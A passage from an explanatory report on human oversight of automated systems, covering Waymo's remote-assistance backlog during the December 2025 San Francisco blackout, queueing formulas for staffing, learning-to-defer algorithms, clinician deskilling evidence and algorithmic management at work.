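That wording refers to wherever the operator is and does not mention a control room, so it seems to leave room for remote operation. It does not by itself authorise any particular arrangement. For plants that do not depend on human action, the eCFR text also requires operators to be able to receive plant data, send staff to the plant promptly and carry out their emergency duties immediately.

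Part 53's definitions do not mention autonomous operation, but they do cover automation and load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. K&L Gates notes that the older rules do not allow load following, while Part 53 permits it with appropriate measures. Software could therefore set a reactor's power output while a person remains able to stop it.

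If that person worked in another city, they would need a communications link to reach the controls. NuScale's crews sat a few steps from their controls, so their results would be weak evidence about a remote crew. A staffing test for remote operators would need to include a slow or broken link, ideally during trouble at the reactor, since a storm or an earthquake could cause both.

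## Remote assistance for robotaxis: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

When a Waymo robotaxi's software cannot decide how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who may be in another country. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars sent more questions than the workers could answer promptly. Many cars waited in the road, and a few got in the way of emergency crews.

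This was automated task allocation, because the software applied rules that Waymo's engineers had written to determine when to hand a decision to a person. Waymo's managers decided how many people would be available to take these requests.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where an unusual arrangement of cones marks a shifted or closed lane. The software sends a question to a worker, who can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it to see what happened just before, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Some questions are multiple-choice, and the worker can give the car a path to follow, according to ABC15. The software gets through most such situations without help.

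The workers respond to requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. They do not monitor particular cars, so a worker would normally learn of a problem only if the software flagged it, and would have to work out the scene from scratch each time. Only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

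Waymo presents its software's ability to reject remote workers' advice as a safeguard, but this safeguard does not always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman argues that these workers are in a real sense drivers, even though they cannot fully control the car remotely.

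In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. About half the workers were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has not published the number on duty during the blackout, when its fleet was a little smaller, at more than 2,500 cars.

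### From the power cut to the pause in service

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article republished by Mass Transit, reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo's press team told the Chronicle that the service was still running and that staff were monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire.

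Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., nearly five hours after the lights began to fail. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. At about 8:24 p.m., the mayor was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also requests a "confirmation check" from a remote worker before the car crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage had caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

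Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Some accounts of the city's March 2026 hearing reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The Assembly's count of stops is more plausible, because Fortune reported that Waymo ran hundreds of cars in San Francisco, and one car could stop several times.

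At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. Firefighters next to a stopped car could see the problem but had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo who could move it.

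KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, by Waymo's count, and that first responders had to move two more. In most of the 1,593 stops, therefore, the car seems to have driven on once it had an answer or the way had cleared. The delays still mattered, because a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes does harm even if it then drives on.

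### Why the requests piled up

Waymo's account of a backlog is believable but incomplete. Even if the cars made all 7,000 crossings before the service stopped at 6 p.m., they averaged only about 24 a minute. At that rate, with a request at every crossing, each request would have had to take nearly three minutes to keep all 70 workers on duty worldwide busy. Either the requests came in sharp bursts, or they took a long time to answer, or not all of the workers were available to San Francisco. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, or requests about problems other than dark signals, such as junctions where police officers were directing traffic.

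Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith wondered whether the power cut had interrupted wireless communications, or whether the software had rejected everything the workers recommended. Smith had also seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to handle, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could waste a worker's time on a car that couldn't move until another did.

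Koopman told reporters that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that remote workers are there for when the system does not respond as it should. Cummings therefore argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures. Both experts said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

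At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked how Waymo could justify relying on workers in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that the workers' location had made no difference. Jain was probably right. Waymo says a signal typically takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way for its US centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, and an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. Mahmood was also concerned about the number of workers, which probably mattered more. SFCTA notes that Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of workers to cars, although the company had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

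### How long a request waits

Engineers who plan call centres use a formula that also applies to remote assistance. Suppose there are c workers, each of whom handles μ requests a minute on average, and λ requests arrive each minute. The mean wait before a worker picks up a request is:

W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

The bottom of the fraction is the spare capacity, meaning the number of extra requests the workers could handle each minute. P(wait) is the probability that a new request finds every worker busy. It comes from the Erlang C formula, in which a stands for λ/μ, the average number of workers the requests would keep busy:

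P(wait) = X / (S + X)

X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, that the time each one takes varies randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), and that λ is less than cμ. Here is an invented example with 10 workers who each take one minute per request on average:

| Requests a minute | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
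|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 4 seconds |
| 9 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 20 | Almost certain | Keeps growing |

The workers are busy 70% of the time in the first row and 95% of the time in the third. The idle 30% in the first row keeps the wait down to a few seconds, though a manager might see it as waste. Increasing requests by about a third, from 7 a minute to 9.5, makes the mean wait more than 20 times as long.

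At 20 requests a minute, the formula no longer applies because the queue never stabilizes. The workers finish 10 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. A car that joined the queue then would wait another 30 minutes if the workers took requests in order. Even if arrivals then fell back to 7 a minute, the workers would need 100 minutes to clear the backlog.

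For the same reason, calling in more staff doesn't help immediately. If 15 extra workers started after half an hour while requests kept arriving at 20 a minute, they and the original 10 would need an hour to clear the queue. Extra workers would help most if they started before the backlog was large. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo could increase remote assistance according to demand, but Waymo's representatives could not say how many people it had added for surges.

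### One cause, many requests

On an ordinary day, the problems that cars meet are mostly unrelated. One car might reach a badly parked lorry while another, across town, finds a row of cones. If requests for help average 7 a minute and arrive independently, a minute with 20 or more would occur by chance about once every 16 days, but half an hour at that rate would practically never occur. A company that studied months of ordinary records could reasonably conclude that 10 workers were plenty.

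A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, so when one car needs help, others probably do too. Records from ordinary operation contain almost no information about how large the surge in requests for help could be, because that depends on how many cars are in the affected area and how their software responds to a dark traffic signal. Hiring enough people to handle the usual random variation in requests gives little protection against such a surge.

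Congestion can then make the surge worse. A car waiting for an answer may block other cars, whose software may then send requests too. Crowded junctions are also harder to judge on video, so workers may take longer over each request. In the formula, λ goes up while μ goes down. If the 10 workers in the example took two minutes per request instead of one, they could handle only 5 a minute, and the queue would grow even at the ordinary rate of 7 requests a minute.

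Sharing workers between cities gives some protection, since a blackout in San Francisco does not cut power in Phoenix. It would not protect against a faulty software update that caused every car in the fleet to request help at once.

### Why the threshold and the staffing belong together

An engineer who decides how readily a car requests help also decides how much work the remote staff will have. Suppose the 10 workers already get 7 ordinary requests a minute when a blackout begins, and the cars reach 26 dark signals a minute. If the software requests confirmation at half of those signals, it adds 13 requests, for a total of 20 a minute, which would need more than 20 workers. To keep the total at 9, it could request confirmation at only 2 of the 26 signals, or about 8%.

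Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, makes this argument about AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *SARC* proposes a way to build legal and other limits into an agent's software, including rules on when the agent must ask a person to decide. Besanson applies the Erlang C formula to those requests and concludes that the rules for asking must take into account how many people will answer. The wait must also be shorter than what Besanson calls the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost mounting up. If the wait is longer, the agent still asks a person, but the answer comes too late.

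Waymo's explanation suggests that its confirmation checks no longer suited the size of its fleet. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution during early deployment, and after the blackout it began adjusting them "to match our current scale". A check that is easy to staff for a small fleet can become unmanageable as the fleet grows, even if nobody changes the check.

Besanson's paper also requires the system to refuse an action by default if nobody answers in time. In its example, an agent needs approval for any purchase of €50,000 or more, and the purchase does not go ahead if no one responds within 600 seconds. This is sensible for a purchase, because a company can usually place the order the next day. The equivalent for a car at a junction is to stay where it is, and cars that did this blocked the streets during the blackout.

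A robotaxi therefore needs a better default, such as pulling over somewhere harmless while it waits. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard for a safe stop should have a minimum requirement. Smith also suggested that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, might not qualify as highly automated. Reaching the kerb may be difficult in a traffic jam, so the software would have to start looking for a place to stop before the queue became long.

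### What California now requires

California adopted new robotaxi rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and that companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, so it can act on Koopman and Cummings's concern about growth.

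The 30-second rule addresses the hotline failure, but the Assembly's account of the rules includes no such limit for requests from the cars. If a company moved remote workers onto the telephones to meet the rule, the cars might wait longer for help, and first responders might then have more reasons to call. The rules also require remote assistants to be able to immobilise a car. This could prevent a crash, but it would not have helped in the blackout, when the cars had already stopped and needed someone to get them moving.

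Companies must now report when their cars become immobilised, including how long each was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only stops in which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Taken literally, it would include the 60 or so cars that crews moved during the blackout but exclude most of the 1,593 long stops. To judge whether a company had enough remote workers, a regulator would also need the waiting times, especially the longest.

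Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote workers stepped in, and all seven refused to say. When the office published its findings in March 2026, no federal standards for remote assistance existed. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

### Fewer requests or more staff

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams by proceeding without the extra check. Besanson makes a similar but more general argument that halving the requests to a saturated queue helps more than adding staff.

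The invented example partly supports this. At 9.5 requests a minute, halving the requests would cut the mean wait from 100 seconds to less than half a second. But hiring one extra worker would cut it to about 22 seconds, which might be good enough and would not require the cars to make more decisions alone. At 20 requests a minute, either halving the requests or doubling the staff from 10 to 20 would give the workers exactly as much work as they could do, leaving no spare time to clear the existing backlog.

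Sending fewer requests is more practical than adding workers, because a software update can reach the whole fleet, while a company has to find and train extra workers. It also helps workers focus on the requests that matter, since people who approve one routine request after another tend to check less carefully. Whether it is safe depends on how often the workers' answers had changed what the cars did. Removing the check would lose little if workers at dark signals almost always told the car to go, but it would be dangerous if they regularly told it to wait for a cyclist or a police officer. Waymo could work out from its records how often workers changed what the cars did, but it has not published the figure. The 7,000 crossings are not enough to show that removing the check is safe, because they include crossings that a worker had confirmed.

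Two later incidents show the limits of preparing cars for one particular emergency, since better information about power cuts would not have helped in either. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to drive the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Independence Day holiday.

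Some failures occur because a car is overconfident, and requesting help less often could make them worse. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a car that tried to pass a police vehicle weaving across a California freeway to hold back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents. Later that month, the company issued a recall by software update that also covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Police officers directed traffic this way during the blackout, so a car that had learned only to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop might have crossed when an officer wanted it to wait.

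Reducing requests is therefore a good remedy for common situations where the company has evidence that the check rarely changes anything. The company still needs spare workers for situations that nobody has prepared the cars for. Koopman's option of taking cars off the road early also reduces requests, without letting the software decide more on its own. In the example, a rule that stopped new trips once the expected wait reached two minutes would take effect about two minutes into the surge, with 20 requests waiting instead of 300. The company would still need spare workers to help the cars already out park or get home.

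Waymo seems to have moved in this direction. When a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, the company, which had already reduced the number of cars on the road, paused its service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams.

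## Deferral algorithms that choose which cases a person sees

Waymo's engineers wrote rules for when a car should ask a remote worker for help. Other systems learn from data when to involve a person, by estimating whether the algorithm or the person would decide each case better. A bank could use such a system to choose which account applications go to a fraud analyst, and a hospital could use one to choose which X-rays go to a radiologist. Researchers call it deferral when an algorithm passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Deferral determines how many cases people see, and which ones, so it also determines how much practice they get.

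### How an algorithm learns to defer

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces programs that can decline to answer back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. The simplest kind hands a person any case in which its confidence is below a threshold. In 2018, David Madras and two colleagues objected that this ignores how good the person is. An X-ray that is hard for the software may also be hard for the radiologist, in which case handing it over gains nothing. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the algorithm accounts for the person's errors as well as its own.

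For a case x, let C_model(x) be the expected cost of letting the model decide and C_person(x) the expected cost of letting the person decide. Let r(x) be 1 if the algorithm defers the case and 0 if it does not. Developers train the algorithm to minimise the average of:

(1 − r(x)) × C_model(x) + r(x) × C_person(x)

Only one of the two terms applies to each case, so the best rule is to defer whenever C_person(x) is lower than C_model(x). If all errors are equally bad and the person's time isn't counted, each case goes to whoever is more likely to be right. An analyst who is right 93% of the time would get an application on which the model has a 90% chance of being right, but not one on which it has a 97% chance. If missing a fraud costs much more than turning away an honest customer, the analyst might also get cases on which the model is right more often than the analyst but misses more fraud.

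The algorithm has to estimate the person's accuracy from past decisions. Most versions then assume that the person's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, however many of those cases the algorithm sends them.

### Limited time and tired experts

Taken literally, the rule could send every case to the best analyst on a team. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added limits on each person's workload in a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, at once. If aᵢ is the analyst or model that decides case i, and Hⱼ is the number of cases analyst j can handle, the solver's task is to:

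maximise Σᵢ P(correct | case i, aᵢ), with at most Hⱼ cases for each analyst j

DeCCaF's training gives costly errors more weight. Alves and colleagues tested it on artificial bank-account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one setting, errors cost 4.01 units per 100 cases when the model decided every case, 3.5 when cases were assigned at random to the analysts or the model, and 3.19 with DeCCaF. In another setting, where false alarms had a very low cost, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

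Alves and colleagues also warned against the common practice of training the model and the deferral rule together without penalising the model for errors on cases it will defer to people. Such a model does worst on those cases, so the system performs badly if the people who normally handle them are unavailable.

DeCCaF limits how much work people get, but its simulated analysts are as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. Real experts' accuracy varies more. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

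Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed an algorithm called FALCON that allows for tiredness. They describe a person's accuracy w after ρ cases in a session with a curve in two parts:

Warming up: w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

Tiring: w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Accuracy climbs until the person has handled ρ_peak cases, then falls towards w_base, most steeply around case ρ_mid. The number k sets how sudden the fall is. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Every case the algorithm defers uses up some of the person's capacity for later ones, so FALCON learns to plan over the whole session.

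FALCON also keeps the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% to leave the AI with about 40% of the cases. They compared methods by a score that roughly averages accuracy over every possible split of the work. On one standard set of images, FALCON scored about 2.5 points higher than the best competing method when people barely tired, and more than 4 points higher when they tired at a normal or rapid rate.

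These results come from simulated people, although one test used a fatigue curve from real film readers, whose performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON also resets the simulated person at the start of each session to represent a night's rest, so it leaves out any skill that people gain or lose over months.

Tiredness and lack of practice both lower a radiologist's accuracy, but a tired radiologist needs fewer cases, while one who is out of practice needs more. An algorithm that models only tiredness would send fewer cases to both. In the simulator experiments on monitoring, people similarly missed events both when they had too little to do and when they had too much.

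Mou and colleagues built a system that learns from the person's recent record of right and wrong answers and from how far into a session the person is, without assuming any particular curve. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, and accuracy was 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with standard learning to defer. The smallest of these gains could have been due to chance.

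But the system gets feedback about the person only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to someone whose accuracy has dropped, it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to collect this feedback. They also point out that moving work away from a person who seems unreliable reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is making errors.

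### When cases queue for a person

The Erlang C formula used in the robotaxi example treats the flow of requests as given. Two models from 2026 instead let the amount of human checking depend on how busy people are.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies software that gives each task a risk score and escalates the riskier ones to people. In its model, the software should escalate a task when the expected cost of automating it is at least the cost of reviewing it plus the cost of delaying the rest of the queue. The threshold for escalation therefore rises as the backlog grows. It usually falls when the software becomes less reliable, because each automated decision is more dangerous. If tasks that are too risky to automate arrive faster than people can review them, no threshold can keep the system both safe and stable.

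One paper simulated a content moderation service that received 10 tasks a minute and had five reviewers, each able to handle 1.2 a minute. Their combined capacity was therefore 6 a minute, although the paper gives 7.5. At either rate, they could not review every task. The best policy had a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold, but the fixed threshold was a weak baseline because it left the reviewers mostly idle. A policy that responded only to the backlog had nearly as low a cost as the best one, but a higher rate of severe errors (4.65% compared with 2.54%).

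Wang and Rachev assume that human quality is "perfect and constant", so escalating a task always removes the risk of error. They suggest adding fatigue in future work.

In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), *Queue & AI*, people check drafts written by AI, and some errors get past them and come back later as extra work. The model predicts that a reviewer will check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above:

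π* = θ / (κK)

Here θ is the cost of delaying other tasks per unit of review time, κ is the reviewer's skill at catching errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. Congestion raises θ, so reviewers let more drafts through unchecked. In one illustration, risky drafts became more common, and the added congestion raised the threshold for checking a draft from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers checked more selectively even though the drafts were more dangerous.

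In the model, reviewers are imperfect but their skill never changes. Bartolucci and Vivo note that sending more work to AI may affect how much practice reviewers get, but leave this for later research. Under their formula, if lost practice halved κ and θ stayed the same, the threshold would double, so reviewers would check fewer drafts and get even less practice.

### An example in which skill depends on practice

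In an example with invented numbers, an organisation has 1,000 cases a week. A model's accuracy rises evenly from 80% on the hardest case to 100% on the easiest. A person's accuracy is 82% plus 0.01 percentage points for each case they handle that week, regardless of which cases they are. At first the person handles all 1,000, so their accuracy is 92%.

The organisation then installs an algorithm that sends the person only the cases where they are currently more accurate than the model. The model's accuracy is below 92% on 600 cases, so the person's load falls to 600. With less practice, the person's accuracy drops to 88%. The model is now more accurate on 200 of those 600 cases, so the algorithm stops sending them too.

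| Cases sent to the person | Correct decisions at first | Person's accuracy once skill adjusts | Correct decisions once skill adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 920 |
| 600 | 936 | 88% | 912 |
| 400 | 916 | 86% | 908 |
| 300 | 909 | 85% | 906 |
| 250 | 906 | 84.5% | 905 |
| 200 (where it settles) | 904 | 84% | 904 |

Each reduction in the person's load initially increases the number of correct decisions, so a manager who tested each one for a week would approve them all. But the process settles at 904 correct decisions, 16 fewer than before the organisation installed the algorithm. The model alone would get 900 right, so the manager might also conclude that the person is hardly worth keeping.

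If the model fails, a person who is 84% accurate has to take all 1,000 cases, five times the usual load. Even if the person could get through them, only about 840 decisions would be correct at first, compared with 920 originally. The person still has the authority and controls to take over, but is out of practice and probably lacks the time.

The result assumes that skill depends on practice, and it varies with the strength of that effect. If skill stayed at 92% regardless of workload, the algorithm would permanently raise correct decisions to 936. With half the practice effect (87% plus 0.005 points per case, which gives 92% at 1,000 cases), the person's load would settle at about 467 cases and the total at about 922. Deferral would then be slightly better than having the person do everything, although the person would still be less accurate if the model failed.

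The example also assumes that all cases are equally good practice. The algorithm sends people the cases that are hardest for the model. People may learn more from these than from routine cases, but they may also end up with a poor sense of what a normal case looks like.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known field evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

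*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

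Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study did not randomise the introduction of AI and has no comparison group. The review notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The study also covers only a few months in one country. Endoscopists performed an average of about 76 colonoscopies each over the six months, too few to show reliably which individuals got worse.

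Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them, which a reminder might partly correct. The study also tests deferral only indirectly, because these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. A deferral algorithm takes whole cases away, so it could reduce practice more.

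The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* also describes evidence on the long-term effects as scarce.

One study points in the opposite direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI detection with others who had trained conventionally, and the AI-trained group later had better quality measures. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. It also concerns how beginners learn, while the Polish before-and-after study concerns whether experts keep their skills. AI could plausibly help beginners by pointing out polyps they would have missed, and still harm experts.

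Studies of learners in other fields are less encouraging. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite an experiment in which school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, once they lost access, did worse than classmates who had never used it. In another study they cite, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library worked only slightly faster on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

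*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a clearer measure, the "skilling effect" of past assistance on the decisions people make without it. The value is negative if assistance has made people worse and positive if it has made them better. Researchers have to separate this effect from changes in the cases, the working environment and people's general experience. A hospital could do this fairly well by introducing AI to randomly chosen doctors before the rest and testing all of them at the same time without it.

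It is therefore reasonable to assume that skill depends on practice, but nobody has established how strongly it does under a deferral algorithm. In the example, the strength of this effect determined whether deferral helped or harmed, so an organisation would have to measure it among its own staff.

### Keeping people in practice

Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each expert some randomly chosen cases. Their main reason is fairness, because an algorithm may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, which lowers that analyst's measured performance. Random cases allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining the algorithm. They would also give people practice, including on ordinary cases that the algorithm would otherwise handle itself.

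The next table applies this remedy and two others to the invented example. All three give the person 520 cases a week, and the figures apply after the person's skill has adjusted.

| Arrangement | Cases the person works on | Person's accuracy | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deferral rule alone | 200 | 84% | 904 | 840 |
| A random quarter of all cases goes to the person, and the rule assigns the rest | 520 | 87.2% | 903 | 872 |
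| The 520 hardest cases for the model go to the person | 520 | 87.2% | 910 | 872 |
| The rule assigns all cases, and the person also does 160 for practice | 520 | 87.2% | 913 | 872 |

Reserving a random quarter loses about 1.3 correct decisions in a normal week and gains 32 in a week when the model fails. If only correct decisions count, it is worthwhile when the model fails in more than about one week in 26. The larger drawback is probably the extra labour, since the person works on 320 more cases a week.

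Giving the person the hardest 520 cases takes the same amount of work and produces more correct decisions. But the organisation would not find out how well the person does on easy cases, where the model might also be making unnoticed errors.

For the practice cases, the person decides without seeing the model's answer, but the model's answer is the one used. This arrangement does best in the table because practice improves the person's real decisions without giving any patient or customer a less accurate decision for the sake of training. In reality, people might take less care over decisions that do not count, and they would learn little unless they later found out whether they had been right.

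Another approach is to include the value of practice in the algorithm's objective. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a "developmental objective" for systems that assign work, which would track junior staff's progress and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. If V is the future value of the practice that a case provides, the deferral rule becomes:

defer if C_person(x) − V < C_model(x)

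In the example, a person who handles 200 cases a week becomes 0.01 percentage points more accurate by handling one more, which adds 0.02 correct decisions a week across those 200 cases. The algorithm should therefore send the person the extra case even if they are up to two percentage points less accurate on it than the model. Including the value of having a better backup, which this calculation omits, would justify a larger gap.

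Singh and colleagues list some measures that don't require changing the algorithm. Institutions can set aside places where nobody uses AI, require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to it, or have them commit to a judgment before they see the software's answer.

However, a firm may not choose to protect the skill it will need. In Singh and colleagues' economic model, involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. The firm involves its least skilled workers most if workers cannot change employers, because they have the most to learn, but it may favour more skilled workers if workers can move, because jobs that develop their abilities attract them. A more reliable AI can also weaken the firm's reason to keep people in practice, even though the remaining failures may be just as serious.

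Under a rule like Wang and Rachev's, the software would drop practice cases as soon as a backlog formed, because they add to the queue without preventing an immediate error. A minimum workload for each person, similar to FALCON's but applied over months, would prevent this. The organisation would then need enough staff to meet the minimum even in busy weeks.

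## Algorithmic management and the European rules on human override

Deferral algorithms choose which cases an expert sees. In many workplaces, software also chooses who works on Saturday and which driver takes the next parcel. This is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate workers. Either the worker who receives a bad assignment or the supervisor responsible for the result can usually correct it before it does harm. Algorithmic management can make this harder for both.

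The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These shares are high partly because the definition includes programs that only track working hours. A European Commission survey cited in CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025) gives a better idea of how often software allocates work. It found that one in four EU workers had their schedules allocated automatically, and one in five had their tasks allocated this way.

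### Work that is missing from the data

*Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* (Enriquez and Anttila, 2025) describes a scheduling program that put too few people on an opening shift because it did not account for all the work involved. It also mentions a driver whose route software chose a blocked road, and a courier whose app allowed too little time for a trip because it ignored a steep hill. Enriquez and Anttila argue that someone could have caught such mistakes just by asking a worker.

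An example shows how the scheduling mistake can persist. Suppose a shop's software allows one hour of labour for every 20 sales. The shop makes 30 sales between 7 and 9 a.m., which takes an hour and a half of work, so the software schedules one person for those two hours. But unloading the morning delivery and baking the bread take another three hours, and neither appears in the sales records, so the shift has two hours of labour when it needs four and a half.

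The supervisor will probably come in to help. After two hours, half an hour of work will still be left, and the supervisor will have had no time to fix the roster or deal with other problems. The records will show that the shop made its 30 sales with one person scheduled, so nothing in the data would lead the software to add a second. Pilots' workarounds similarly hid problems with cockpit automation.

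If the supervisor can add someone to next week's roster, the problem is small. But head office may have locked the roster, or may count every change against the shop's labour budget. The supervisor is then still responsible for opening on time, but can do little about the staffing that makes this difficult. The software made the assignment, and managers at head office restricted the supervisor's ability to change it.

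Other employers have avoided this. Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work* describes a program that the telecommunications company BT built to allocate maintenance and repair jobs to its mobile workers. BT designed it with input from those workers and others. The program matched jobs to people more accurately and saved money, while workers kept a say in their schedules and could still respond to unforeseen events in the field.

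### Evidence on workers' health

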